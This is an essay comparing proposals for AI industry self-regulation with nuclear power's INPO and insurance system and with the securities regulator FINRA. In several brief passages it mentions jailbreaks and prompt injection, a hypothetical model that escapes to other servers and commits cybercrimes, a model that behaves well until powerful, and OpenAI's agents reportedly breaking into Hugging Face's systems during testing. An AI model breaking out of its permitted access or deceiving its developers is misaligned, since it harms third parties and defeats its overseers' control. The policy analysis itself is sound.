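But a body that can tighten its standards quickly can relax them just as fast. INPO needed no change in the law to add corrosion inspections after Davis-Besse, or to start sending smaller teams on some visits in 2021. Statutes take longer to change, which delays improvements but also prevents the rules from being weakened quickly when the companies they bind come under pressure.

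AI companies have started to share safety findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, which gives advocates more direct evidence that rivals will do so. The Forum's reasons for confidentiality are similar to INPO's. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

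The Forum wants to separate this voluntary sharing from formal incident reports to a government authority. Events serious enough to meet a defined threshold would go to the authority. Near misses and early warning signs would mostly go through the voluntary channel, where companies can discuss them without triggering a legal duty to report. Nuclear operators similarly tell INPO about many events that federal rules do not require them to report. This division works only if the threshold is sensible, and companies have an interest in setting it high. The Forum says that those who must report should have a say in the definitions.

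### The Frontier Model Forum compared with INPO

The Frontier Model Forum dates from July 2023, when its founders asked it to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. As of May 2026, the other members were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not members.

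All the member companies signed a voluntary sharing agreement, which the Forum made public in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards).
- Threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to steal or tamper with a model.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

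The agreement also allows companies to use the information only for safety or security. If one developer passes on a new jailbreak, for example, the others may use it to test their own models and strengthen their defenses. They may even train a model on synthetic data to close a known safety gap, but they may not use what they learn to build a better product.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that, after almost a year, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said in May that this had led to concrete improvements across its member companies. It published no figures for how much they had shared or how much safer any model had become, so outsiders cannot verify the benefit. Still, finding antitrust and intellectual property terms that six competitors'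 lawyers could accept was an achievement.

The table compares the Forum with INPO.

| Function | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22, including every company licensed to operate a US commercial reactor | Six developers, without xAI or any Chinese company |
| Information sharing | Plants report events to set deadlines, and members must act on recommendations in the two most serious kinds of report | Members share three kinds of information voluntarily and may use it only for safety and security |
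| Standards | Written objectives in 15 areas, which evaluators use to judge each plant | Issue briefs, technical reports and documents on emerging practice |
| Inspections | Teams visit each plant about every two years | None listed |
| Ratings | A grade from 1 to 5, which affects insurance premiums | None listed |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance, suspension | None listed |

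The Frontier Model Forum lists two initiatives, information sharing and a safety research fund, and five workstreams on subjects such as biological risk, cybersecurity and the companies' safety frameworks. None is an inspection program. The Forum does not deter a developer that wants to skip a precaution, because it has no inspectors to catch breaches and no fines to impose.

According to Longterm Wiki, which summarizes the Forum's membership page, member companies must publicly acknowledge AI's risks and disclose their guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. They must review safety throughout a model's life and be able to delay or suspend its release. They must also support safety research, including outside evaluations, and commit money and time for at least three years. These conditions would keep out a company that openly dismissed safety, but they don't specify when a member must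 delay a release, and a company could meet most of them just by having the right written procedures.

Even in information sharing, where the two bodies are most alike, INPO asks more of its members. The Forum's rules set out what a company may do with a warning but, unlike INPO's recommendations, do not appear to require it to act. The Forum's three categories of shared information also cover model weaknesses and attackers' methods more than developers' mistakes. A jailbreak clearly fits, but it is less clear where a company would report that its managers had ignored a failed test to meet a launch date, which is the kind of failure INPO's evaluators look for.

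The Forum could add these functions, but it might not be the right place for them. The nuclear industry has separate organizations for inspection, research, representation and insurance. INPO's Jeff Place described INPO to Gallier as one part of a "fabric" that also includes the Electric Power Research Institute, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the insurer NEIL. The Forum already funds research and files public comments, and it testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. If it also inspected its members, the same office would have to criticize them privately while speaking publicly about their work. Three of the six members are now planning the Standards Authority, which suggests that they want something the Forum does not provide.

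### What its advocates would add

None of these writers thinks that copying INPO would be enough by itself. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) draws on a 1997 article by Rees and Neil Gunningham to attribute INPO's success to three things besides the operators' shared insurance: peer pressure, public trust so fragile that one company's failure could destroy it for all of them, and a standing threat of government action. Trout suggests emphasizing all three for frontier AI.

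An industry body could create its own peer pressure. Nuclear chief executives can embarrass one another over their INPO grades, and AI executives have nothing comparable yet. Whether trust is fragile depends on the public. The threat of regulation has to come from government, and Victor thinks this may be AI's biggest problem, because the US government "seems to have lost that ability to intervene credibly", whoever occupies the White House. Amodei's call for legislation two months later may have made a law more likely, but the prospect of a law is little threat to a company that is asking for one.

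Victor also wants more independence than the companies have offered. He sees embedded evaluators as doing a job similar to INPO's without the independence it needs. INPO is independent of any single company, though not of the industry. Even this limited independence would be harder to achieve in an AI body with five or six members, since each would have a large share of the votes and the budget.

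Government would have to do more than threaten. Victor says regulation has two functions. One is to learn about new risks and how to avoid them, and the other is to impose binding rules with penalties. He credits INPO with keeping to the first, which fairly describes most of its work but also means that INPO is only half of a system. At Peach Bottom, INPO diagnosed the trouble early, and the NRC closed the plant. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* relays remarks in which Scott Morris, the former NRC official, called the two bodies complementary. Frontier developers could set up their own version of INPO now, but no American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors.

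The other advocates accept this to varying degrees. Bhardwaj still considers government action essential, but wants companies to act first because they can start sooner than governments. Trout says his scheme, which would make developers carry insurance against catastrophes, cannot fully replace regulation.

Many researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear power look to nuclear law at least as much as to INPO. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, describes proposals based on nuclear liability law and on "affirmative safety", the principle that developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below a set threshold. It also covers incident reporting, including a proposal that developers decide in advance which events are reportable. An industry body could run the reporting system, but it could not create liability, and if membership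 were voluntary, a developer that failed to show its model was safe could leave.

The advocates are also unsure whether companies will act before a disaster. Victor doubts that any incident so far of AI systems escaping their developers' control has been serious enough to prompt a real system of self-regulation. He still wants the companies to start now, because if they wait, they could have to bring in more developers from the United States, China and elsewhere.

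## The case for making insurers the enforcers

INPO's heaviest sanction is suspension, which matters mainly because a suspended plant would struggle to get insurance. Some people who want AI developers to police themselves would therefore start with insurance. An insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has good reason to inspect the developer closely, and to charge more or refuse cover if it finds problems. This approach also doesn't rely on rival developers to punish one another, unless they own the insurer.

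Cristian Trout has made this case in the most detail, in a short paper in 2024 and a long article in December 2025. His model is nuclear insurance, which relies on federal law more than one might expect.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers the public's claims for injury and property damage after an accident at a commercial nuclear plant. It caps the operators' total liability, which encouraged private companies to invest in reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) gives the current amounts for this coverage and for the separate insurance on the plants themselves.

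| Layer | What it pays for | Amount | What operators pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary liability insurance | Harm to the public | $500 million per site | A yearly premium, about $1.5 million for the average site |
| Retrospective premiums | Harm to the public above $500 million | About $15 billion from 95 reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, only after an accident |
| Surcharge | Public claims that may exceed the first two layers | About $0.75 billion | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, only after an accident |
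| On-site property insurance | Stabilizing and cleaning up the damaged site | At least $1.06 billion per site | A yearly premium |

The first three layers come to about $16.3 billion. If that ran out, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

A retrospective premium is a payment that every insured firm owes after an accident at any one of them. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this layer of nuclear insurance a system of industry self-insurance, with equal shares for all reactors of at least 100 megawatts. If an accident caused $2 billion of harm to the public, the primary insurance would pay $500 million. The operators, including the owner of the damaged reactor, would owe the remaining $1.5 billion, or about $16 million for each reactor.

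Retrospective premiums therefore give operators a reason to worry about one another's plants. They give an operator much less reason to be careful with its own, because it pays only a small fraction of the public's losses above $500 million. However, the operator could still lose a very expensive reactor.

Claims from Three Mile Island never reached this second layer. Private insurers had $140 million available for public claims at the time, and had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Trout points out that a 1975 amendment to the Act had made operators liable for retrospective premiums, but they formed a mutual insurer and an inspection body only after the accident. So a legal duty to pay for one another's accidents was not enough to make them police one another. The accident hurt the industry far more through lost public trust and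 new regulation than through claims, and that seems to have changed the operators' minds.

### What a bad inspection costs

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers, sells the primary liability cover. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants, send their findings and recommendations to the operators, and give each plant an engineering rating that raises or lowers its premium.

NEIL, which sells the on-site property cover, is a mutual insurer, so its policyholders own it and pay for one another's losses. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) traces how the government, private insurers and power companies built the insurance system together. Relying on that article, Trout reports that NEIL requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections when setting their premiums.

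The sums at stake in the liability premium are small. If a bad inspection raised the average site's premium by 30 percent, the operator would pay about $450,000 more a year, far less than the $10 million that Place estimates even a simple scram costs. NEIL's premiums are presumably higher, because an accident can wreck a reactor without doing much harm to the public, as Three Mile Island did. Even so, Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to tough private reviews, and explicitly not to costly penalties.

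Losing cover altogether would be far more serious. Federal rules require every site to carry on-site property insurance, only NEIL currently provides it, and NEIL insures only INPO members. An operator suspended by INPO could soon be in breach of NRC rules. INPO and NEIL have this power because the government made the insurance compulsory; otherwise, an operator could go without it and save the premium.

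### When insurance makes companies more careful

The standard objection to using insurance as a safety tool is moral hazard: a company has less reason to prevent accidents if someone else will pay for them. Insurers can limit this by inspecting companies, setting conditions for coverage, charging careful customers less, and leaving customers to pay the first part of any loss. Trout (2025) examines when these measures outweigh the moral hazard, so that there is less harm with insurance than without it.

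He answers that two conditions must hold. First, the companies' incentives must be flawed, because insurance cannot help if the companies already take the right amount of care. Second, the insurer must have both the means and a reason to correct them.

The evidence that insurers make their customers safer is mixed. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, insurance seems to reduce rare, severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but to have little effect on small, frequent pollution, or even to increase it. In an American study of car insurance, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer. But insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused more on coaching them to avoid lawsuits than on how they treat their staff.

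The employers' case illustrates what Trout considers the worst way for insurance to fail. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm, but it can also save money by making harm harder to prove in court. His 2024 paper proposed a liability rule that would discourage the second approach. It would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A frontier developer's liability for the resulting harm would be:

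- **Strict.** The developer would pay whether or not it had been careless, so it would gain little by hiding evidence of carelessness.
- **Exclusive.** Victims would claim only from the developer. This would reduce litigation, and insurers could put all their capacity behind one policy instead of spreading it across the developer's suppliers and customers.
- **Limited.** A cap would keep premiums affordable. It would be well above what the developer could pay by itself, though Trout suspects that a cap much higher than $200 billion would not make anyone more careful and would only discourage development.

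Strict liability matters even more if a single insurer covers the whole industry. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it tends to compare the company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers every developer would therefore have a reason to discourage safety advances, since an advance at one developer would make all the others look negligent. Strict liability would remove that reason, because developers would be liable whether or not they were negligent.

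### What is wrong with developers' incentives

Trout expects insurers to do little about everyday product failures, because a product that fails often, such as a chatbot that invents facts, already loses sales. He thinks insurers could do the most about rare catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers. One of his examples is a model that escapes to other servers while its developer is still testing it, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Seven months after he published this example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a smaller but broadly similar event.

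In 2024, Trout thought an important reason to require insurance was that developers might be judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm they caused. In a 2025 article, he tested this by asking which companies could survive a $20 billion bill, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller start-ups might have gone bankrupt, though the largest of them have grown so much since then that bankruptcy is now less likely.

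To his surprise, Trout concluded that other problems matter more. Developers are racing for a market they think will be enormous. Safety research is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to rivals. Founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident, and the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident.

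Many people will share that intuition, but it also counts against insurance. If having $20 billion of their own at risk would not make developers more careful, it is hard to see why a much smaller premium would. Trout's best answer is that developers would be certain to pay the premium this year, which would make an optimistic founder take account of a risk they would otherwise ignore. An insurer would also assess the size of the risk independently and could require particular precautions.

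Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and could well benefit if more people saw insurance as a way to regulate AI. He says the company did not fund the research. He also argues against forcing companies to insure the smaller product risks that firms like his have begun to cover, which would be surprising if he were only promoting his employer's business.

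### What insurers already cover

Developers have ordinary business insurance. Some of it pays when faulty software or advice costs a customer money, and some when a product injures people or damages property. In rare cases, a cyber policy might pay if an AI system created a security hole. When Trout wrote, few of these policies mentioned AI. Insurers may therefore be covering a risk they have neither priced nor excluded, which they call "silent AI". Brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the harms seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations, and courts tend to side with the policyholder if the wording is ambiguous.

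Insurers have been moving to protect themselves. In November 2025, the insurance data company Verisk was about to introduce standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Other companies now sell cover designed for AI, including start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo, AiShelter and Trout's employer, and large insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re. As of December 2025, these products covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. AI vendors also offer some protection. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims.

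Almost no insurer covers catastrophes. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on any one claim. Insurers therefore currently have no financial reason to inspect developers for the risk of the accidents that people worry about most.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

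Trout doesn't expect this gap to close by itself, so he wants the law to require insurance. He compares two versions of such a law.

The version he rejects would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for the business, write as many exclusions as the law allowed, and mostly wait for claims to learn what the risks were. The largest developers would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A pure captive has no independent reason to be strict, because its gains and losses belong to the company it is supposed to discipline.

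The version he prefers would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more, from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength. The policy could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and the developer could not insure itself through a pure captive. With so much at stake on a handful of policies, the insurer would have to work out how accidents might happen and try to prevent them, instead of waiting for them.

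It is not clear who would sell this cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of it, for 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount a year. He thinks probably no one would sell cover above about $500 million. Nuclear liability insurance costs 0.3 percent a year, or $1.5 million for $500 million of cover.

He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer like NEIL, and threaten to make commercial insurers form a joint pool if the developers did not. Even scholars who are skeptical of insurance as regulation, he notes, accept that mutuals can be good at preventing losses. Their owners pay for every accident, know the business and can put pressure on one another. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does. Its premiums would be lower than a commercial pool's because it would return any surplus to the developers.

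The threat has a weaker precedent than Trout implies. He cites American Nuclear Insurers as an example of the government forcing insurers to offer cover, but the group describes itself as a voluntary association and dates its founding to 1956, the year before the Price-Anderson Act. The government did make the business much more attractive by capping liability and promising to pay some losses itself. For AI, a similar offer might work better than a threat.

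A new mutual would also need a lot of money on its first day. NEIL (2025) aims to keep enough to pay for two losses at the full policy limit. With limits of $2 billion, an AI mutual following this rule would need $4 billion, or $800 million from each of five members. If it charged the 6 to 10 percent that commercial insurers quoted, it would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year. Building that reserve from premiums alone would take at least four to seven years without a serious accident, so the members would have to put in capital at the start or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

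The developers could do all this without waiting for a law, and might get a head start. But a voluntary mutual would have little power over a member that could leave and go uninsured. The compulsory cover, the ban on pure captives and the liability rule all require legislation, so Trout's scheme is more a way to use the law than an alternative to it.

### Five developers in place of 95 reactors

The nuclear pool can raise about $15 billion after a very large accident by charging each reactor up to $158 million. Five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same amount, about 19 times the maximum charge per reactor.

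Comparing a developer with a single reactor exaggerates the difference, since most operators own several. If INPO's 22 members divided the $15 billion equally, each would owe about $680 million, so a developer's share would be four to five times a typical nuclear company's. Sharing liability would still give the developers a strong reason to watch one another. If one of them had a $2 billion accident and the same $500 million of primary insurance, each of the five would owe $300 million.

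It would also make the pool fragile. If one of five developers failed to pay, a fifth of the money would be missing, whereas one nuclear operator's default would barely affect the total. The developer most likely to fail is also the one that had the accident. The other four would then have to pay $3.75 billion each or leave victims short. The nuclear industry has faced a smaller version of this problem. In 2004, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance of plants owned by limited liability companies. Parent companies are generally not liable for the debts of such companies, so a promise to pay after an accident depends on the finances of the company that makes it. Operators' payments were then also limited to $10 million per plant each year, which made them easier to afford but meant that the full $95.8 million due from a plant could take almost a decade to arrive.

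Equal shares would also be unfair and perhaps ineffective. A $3 billion bill could bankrupt a young company, but Google could afford it. In the nuclear system, companies pay for each reactor they run. Trout suggests that cover might be proportional to a developer's activity, though someone would have to decide whether to measure that by computing power, revenue or number of users.

Retrospective premiums create moral hazard of their own. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would save $1 billion by preventing $1 billion of damage. If it shared that damage equally with four rivals, it would save only $200 million. The rivals would have to pay the other $800 million, and they could avoid that only if they could see what the developer was doing and make it change course.

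### What a top rating is worth

Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of catastrophe cover and has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole amount. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the insurer charged exactly that, and took 30 percent off for developers with the top safety rating, earning that rating would save the developer $3 million a year.

The real price would be higher. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout, the cover would cost $60 million to $100 million, and the discount would be worth $18 million to $30 million. These figures probably overstate the discount, because the quotes were for smaller policies that commercial insurers might actually sell.

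To earn the rating, the developer might have to delay a new model by six weeks for extra safety work. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, or about $1.5 billion every six weeks. A delay would put only part of that at risk, because the company would keep selling its existing models. But losing 0.2 percent of its six-week revenue would cancel out the $3 million saving, and losing 2 percent would cancel out the largest discount, $30 million. Leading developers have grown several-fold since 2025, so these savings are now even smaller relative to their revenue. A developer may also fear losing customers for good, which would make the delay more expensive.

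A 30 percent discount would be worth $1.5 billion only if the full premium were $5 billion. The cover would be $50 billion if that premium were 10 percent of the amount insured, and $500 billion if it only matched the expected loss. Trout thinks $20 billion is about the most commercial insurers could provide to one company.

So the price of insurance is unlikely to affect when a developer launches a model, but a lower premium could still pay for cheaper precautions. Saving a few million dollars a year would fund several security engineers, and a manager who wanted to hire them could point to the saving.

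### The threat of losing cover

If the law allowed only insured developers to train or sell frontier models, losing cover would put all of their future revenue at risk. A six-week suspension of sales would cost OpenAI $1.5 billion at its projected 2025 revenue, about 500 times the $3 million discount. Nearly all of insurers' influence over developers would therefore come from the threat of refusing cover, as it seems to in nuclear power.

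Without such a law, the pressure to insure would have to come largely from customers. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of doing business with large companies. If banks and hospitals also insisted on catastrophe cover, a developer might need it to keep them as customers. This would be weaker than a legal requirement, though it might be quicker to arrange. But buyers usually care about insurance that covers their own losses, and these catastrophes would mostly hurt other people.

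A threat this severe is also hard to use. Trout says it would be a "pyrrhic victory" if AI development stopped completely because nobody would insure it. An insurer that refused to cover a leading developer would face pressure from the developer's customers and investors, and quite possibly from the government. Even INPO had not used its power of suspension as of 2007. An insurer would probably have more everyday influence by attaching conditions to its cover. For example, it could require a developer to fix a security problem within 90 days, and make the developer pay a larger share of any loss until it did.

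### Risks without a history

Insurers normally set prices by studying past claims, and there has been no AI catastrophe to study. Trout looked at how they have handled other risks with little claims history. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Companies that insured businesses against interruption had not considered long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses, as did insurers who had not anticipated the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that insurers can price a danger reasonably well once they have thought of it, even if they know little about its likelihood. He therefore wants insurers to search systematically for new dangers.

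That is encouraging for the AI dangers that experts have already described. However, to reward careful developers, an insurer must be able to tell them from careless ones, not just charge enough overall to cover its losses. If it can only place a developer's yearly risk between 0.5 and 2 percent, the expected loss on $1 billion of cover is between $5 million and $20 million, and a 30 percent discount is small compared with that uncertainty. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody can yet break down the risk that an AI model might deceive its developer in the same way, so a developer rated worse than its rival could easily dispute the rating.

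Accidents could also happen together. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance a year of losing its full $2 billion of cover, and their mutual has $4 billion, enough for two losses. If the accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about one in 100,000, so the mutual is very safe. If the developers share a weakness, so that either all five have an accident or none does, there is a 1 percent chance every year of a $10 billion loss, which the mutual could not fully cover. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases, so a premium based only on expected losses would not reflect the difference.

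AI probably falls between these extremes. Developers use similar methods, and a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Trout's general reply is that regulators make insurers plan for rare disasters, and that his mandate would admit only financially strong insurers. In Europe, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive foreseeable losses over a year with 99.5 percent confidence. That rule would help only if the insurer had recognized the shared weakness, and complying with it could make cover for five similar companies very expensive.

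Some losses would be too large for any insurer. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover every kind of loss, including storms and fires. Devanney believes a Fukushima-scale release of radiation could bring a trillion dollars in American claims. The nuclear pool would cover less than 2 percent of that. If an AI disaster were as expensive, the insurer would pay up to its limit and everyone else would bear the rest, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the risk.

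Trout accepts this. He suggests that the government could cover losses that insurers can't and charge developers for the coverage, which would work like a tax on risk. He also argues that precautions against insurable catastrophes will often reduce the chance of worse ones. That is plausible for security and for tests of dangerous capabilities, but less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause an uninsurable disaster.

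### Lessons from cyber insurance

The closest existing market is insurance against cyberattacks. In an August 2025 paper, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used its record to argue that insurers would do little to make AI safer. Cyber insurers find it hard to judge how secure a company is, so they rely on rough indicators such as its size and sector. They have not coordinated well on collecting data about attacks. After a breach, some have sent in lawyers who buried damaging information, which reduced what the company might owe but made it harder for others to learn from the attack. Trout responds to several of Schwarcz and Wolff's points.

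Trout replies with the market's financial record. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but they paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's cyber premiums in claims. They lost far more in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes mainly to the pandemic, and then recovered. This record rebuts the charge that insurers cannot price cyber risk in total, but not Schwarcz and Wolff's main point, because an insurer can make a steady profit without making its customers safer. Trout acknowledges that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual companies' risk. Insurers also protect their profits by excluding the worst attacks from coverage, and his AI mandate would forbid similar exclusions.

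He has a better reply to the objection that insurers can price only roughly. Even if an insurer cannot tell which developers are more careful, it can charge more to those that operate on a larger scale, which discourages them from expanding too fast. The effect would probably be modest. At an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or about 1 to 1.5 percent of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025.

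Insurers can also avoid the pricing problem by requiring a precaution. Many cyber insurers won't cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Trout suggests that an AI insurer could similarly require defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model reads. But cyber insurers could insist on two-step logins because the method was cheap, widely available and easy to check. There are few precautions of that kind against an AI catastrophe, and an insurer that picked the wrong ones could add paperwork without making developers any safer.

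## The case for an industry standards authority on the FINRA model

INPO and NEIL depend on federal insurance rules to make their threats credible. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, has more direct power because the law requires brokers to join it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in July 2026, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one together. Their version reportedly has no government supervisor, although much of FINRA's power comes from having one.

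### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. Membership was voluntary at first. Congress let brokers form self-regulatory associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), opened the next year. The law allowed NASD's members to deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive. From the 1960s the SEC directly regulated firms that stayed out, until Congress ended that option in 1983.

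FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates, as Deutscher explained in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). It writes rules on matters such as customer treatment and staff supervision, and its examiners check whether firms follow them. It can fine or expel firms that break the rules and ban individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time and about 6 percent of Robinhood's revenue the year before. The same share of OpenAI's projected 2025 revenue would be almost $800 million, far more than a developer could save on insurance by earning a top safety rating.

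The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and can change them itself. Firms can appeal FINRA's penalties within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that the Constitution lets a private body put a company out of business on its own authority when the law requires membership.

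FINRA differs from INPO on almost every point.

| | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, though a plant outside INPO would struggle to get the insurance it needs | Compulsory by law |
| Rules | INPO drafts them with its members | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves most of them |
| Board | INPO's chief executive and those of its members | Members from outside the industry outnumber those from inside |
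| Inspectors | Permanent staff and engineers on loan from other plants | FINRA's own employees |
| Penalties | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, suspension | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals |
| Appeals | No public agency hears them | The SEC hears them, and then the courts |
| Publicity | Grades and reports are confidential | FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions, and anyone can look up a broker's record |

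INPO's evaluators advise managers on how to run a plant better, and can criticize a plant that has broken no rule. FINRA, by contrast, has to prove a violation to a hearing panel, so it needs precise rules. A FINRA for AI could therefore punish a developer for missing a deadline to report an incident, but would find it much harder to punish one for a careless culture.

Even with a supervisor, the brokers' system has failed badly. In 1994, academics noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted certain prices for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 firms in 1996, and they settled. The SEC censured NASD, which both owned the market and policed its dealers, for failing to enforce its rules against them, and NASD had to promise $100 million for better enforcement. The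 large dealers evidently had too much influence over their regulator, and outsiders had to expose the problem. But the SEC had the power to make NASD change, and nobody outside the nuclear industry has that power over INPO.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, similar to FINRA and under federal oversight, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

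His plan would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". It updates them as AI improves.
2. The developer of such a model shares it with the body up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary at first.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. The tests could also look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails.
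4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the American market.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

The AI industry would pay for most of this, because testing takes a lot of computing power and the body would have to compete for expert staff. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. The rules would cover foreign and open models too, but start-ups and academics whose models fell below the frontier would be exempt.

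Developers would help design the first tests, which the body might replace every quarter. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers can't tune their models to pass. This is sensible, but the body would have to become independent of the companies that fund it just when its tests began to determine which products they could sell.

The consequences of failing a test are clear only for the last stage, when a failing model could not enter the American market. During the voluntary stage, a developer could apparently ignore a bad result or not submit the model at all. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, and calls this a first for a major model.

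Hassabis's plan is in some ways more like drug approval than like FINRA. FINRA supervises a firm's conduct all year, while Hassabis's mandatory test would examine a product in the last 30 days before release. He would only encourage developers to adopt good practices such as strong internal security, vetting of key staff and adequate funding for safety research. The test may also come too late, because an unsafe model can do damage before its developer is ready to submit it. For example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

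Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". He did not explain who would make that decision or how the body would enforce it. This power would be by far the strongest in the plan and the hardest to reconcile with competition law.

### The plans from Altman and Amodei

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published their own plans in the same five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans. All proposed that outsiders test frontier models before release, that the United States lead, and that the rules cover only the most capable models.

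The three disagreed about the government's role. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from the agency's first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. OpenAI also published a domestic plan on 2 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed turning recent state AI laws into a federal law that would override state laws, and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

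Hassabis and Amodei differed mainly over timing. Hassabis would keep the tests voluntary until they are shown to work, since a bad test could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Amodei would first create the power to block models, because a dangerous one might arrive before the tests are ready. The choice depends on how soon one expects a dangerous model. Hassabis thinks AI that matches all human cognitive abilities is "probably only a few short years away", which leaves little time for a voluntary stage.

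His rivals nonetheless welcomed his plan. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Their praise committed them to nothing, and a body that starts with voluntary reviews is presumably easier to praise than one that can immediately block a product.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

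When OpenAI confirmed the joint project on 15 September, it said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. Almost everything more specific, including the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, comes from anonymous sources in a report The Information published later that month. In her summary of that report for The Next Web, Stan noted that her publication had not independently verified it.

A fuller summary appeared on a Chinese financial news site. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would have four main tasks:

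- Supporting tests by third parties before a model's release.
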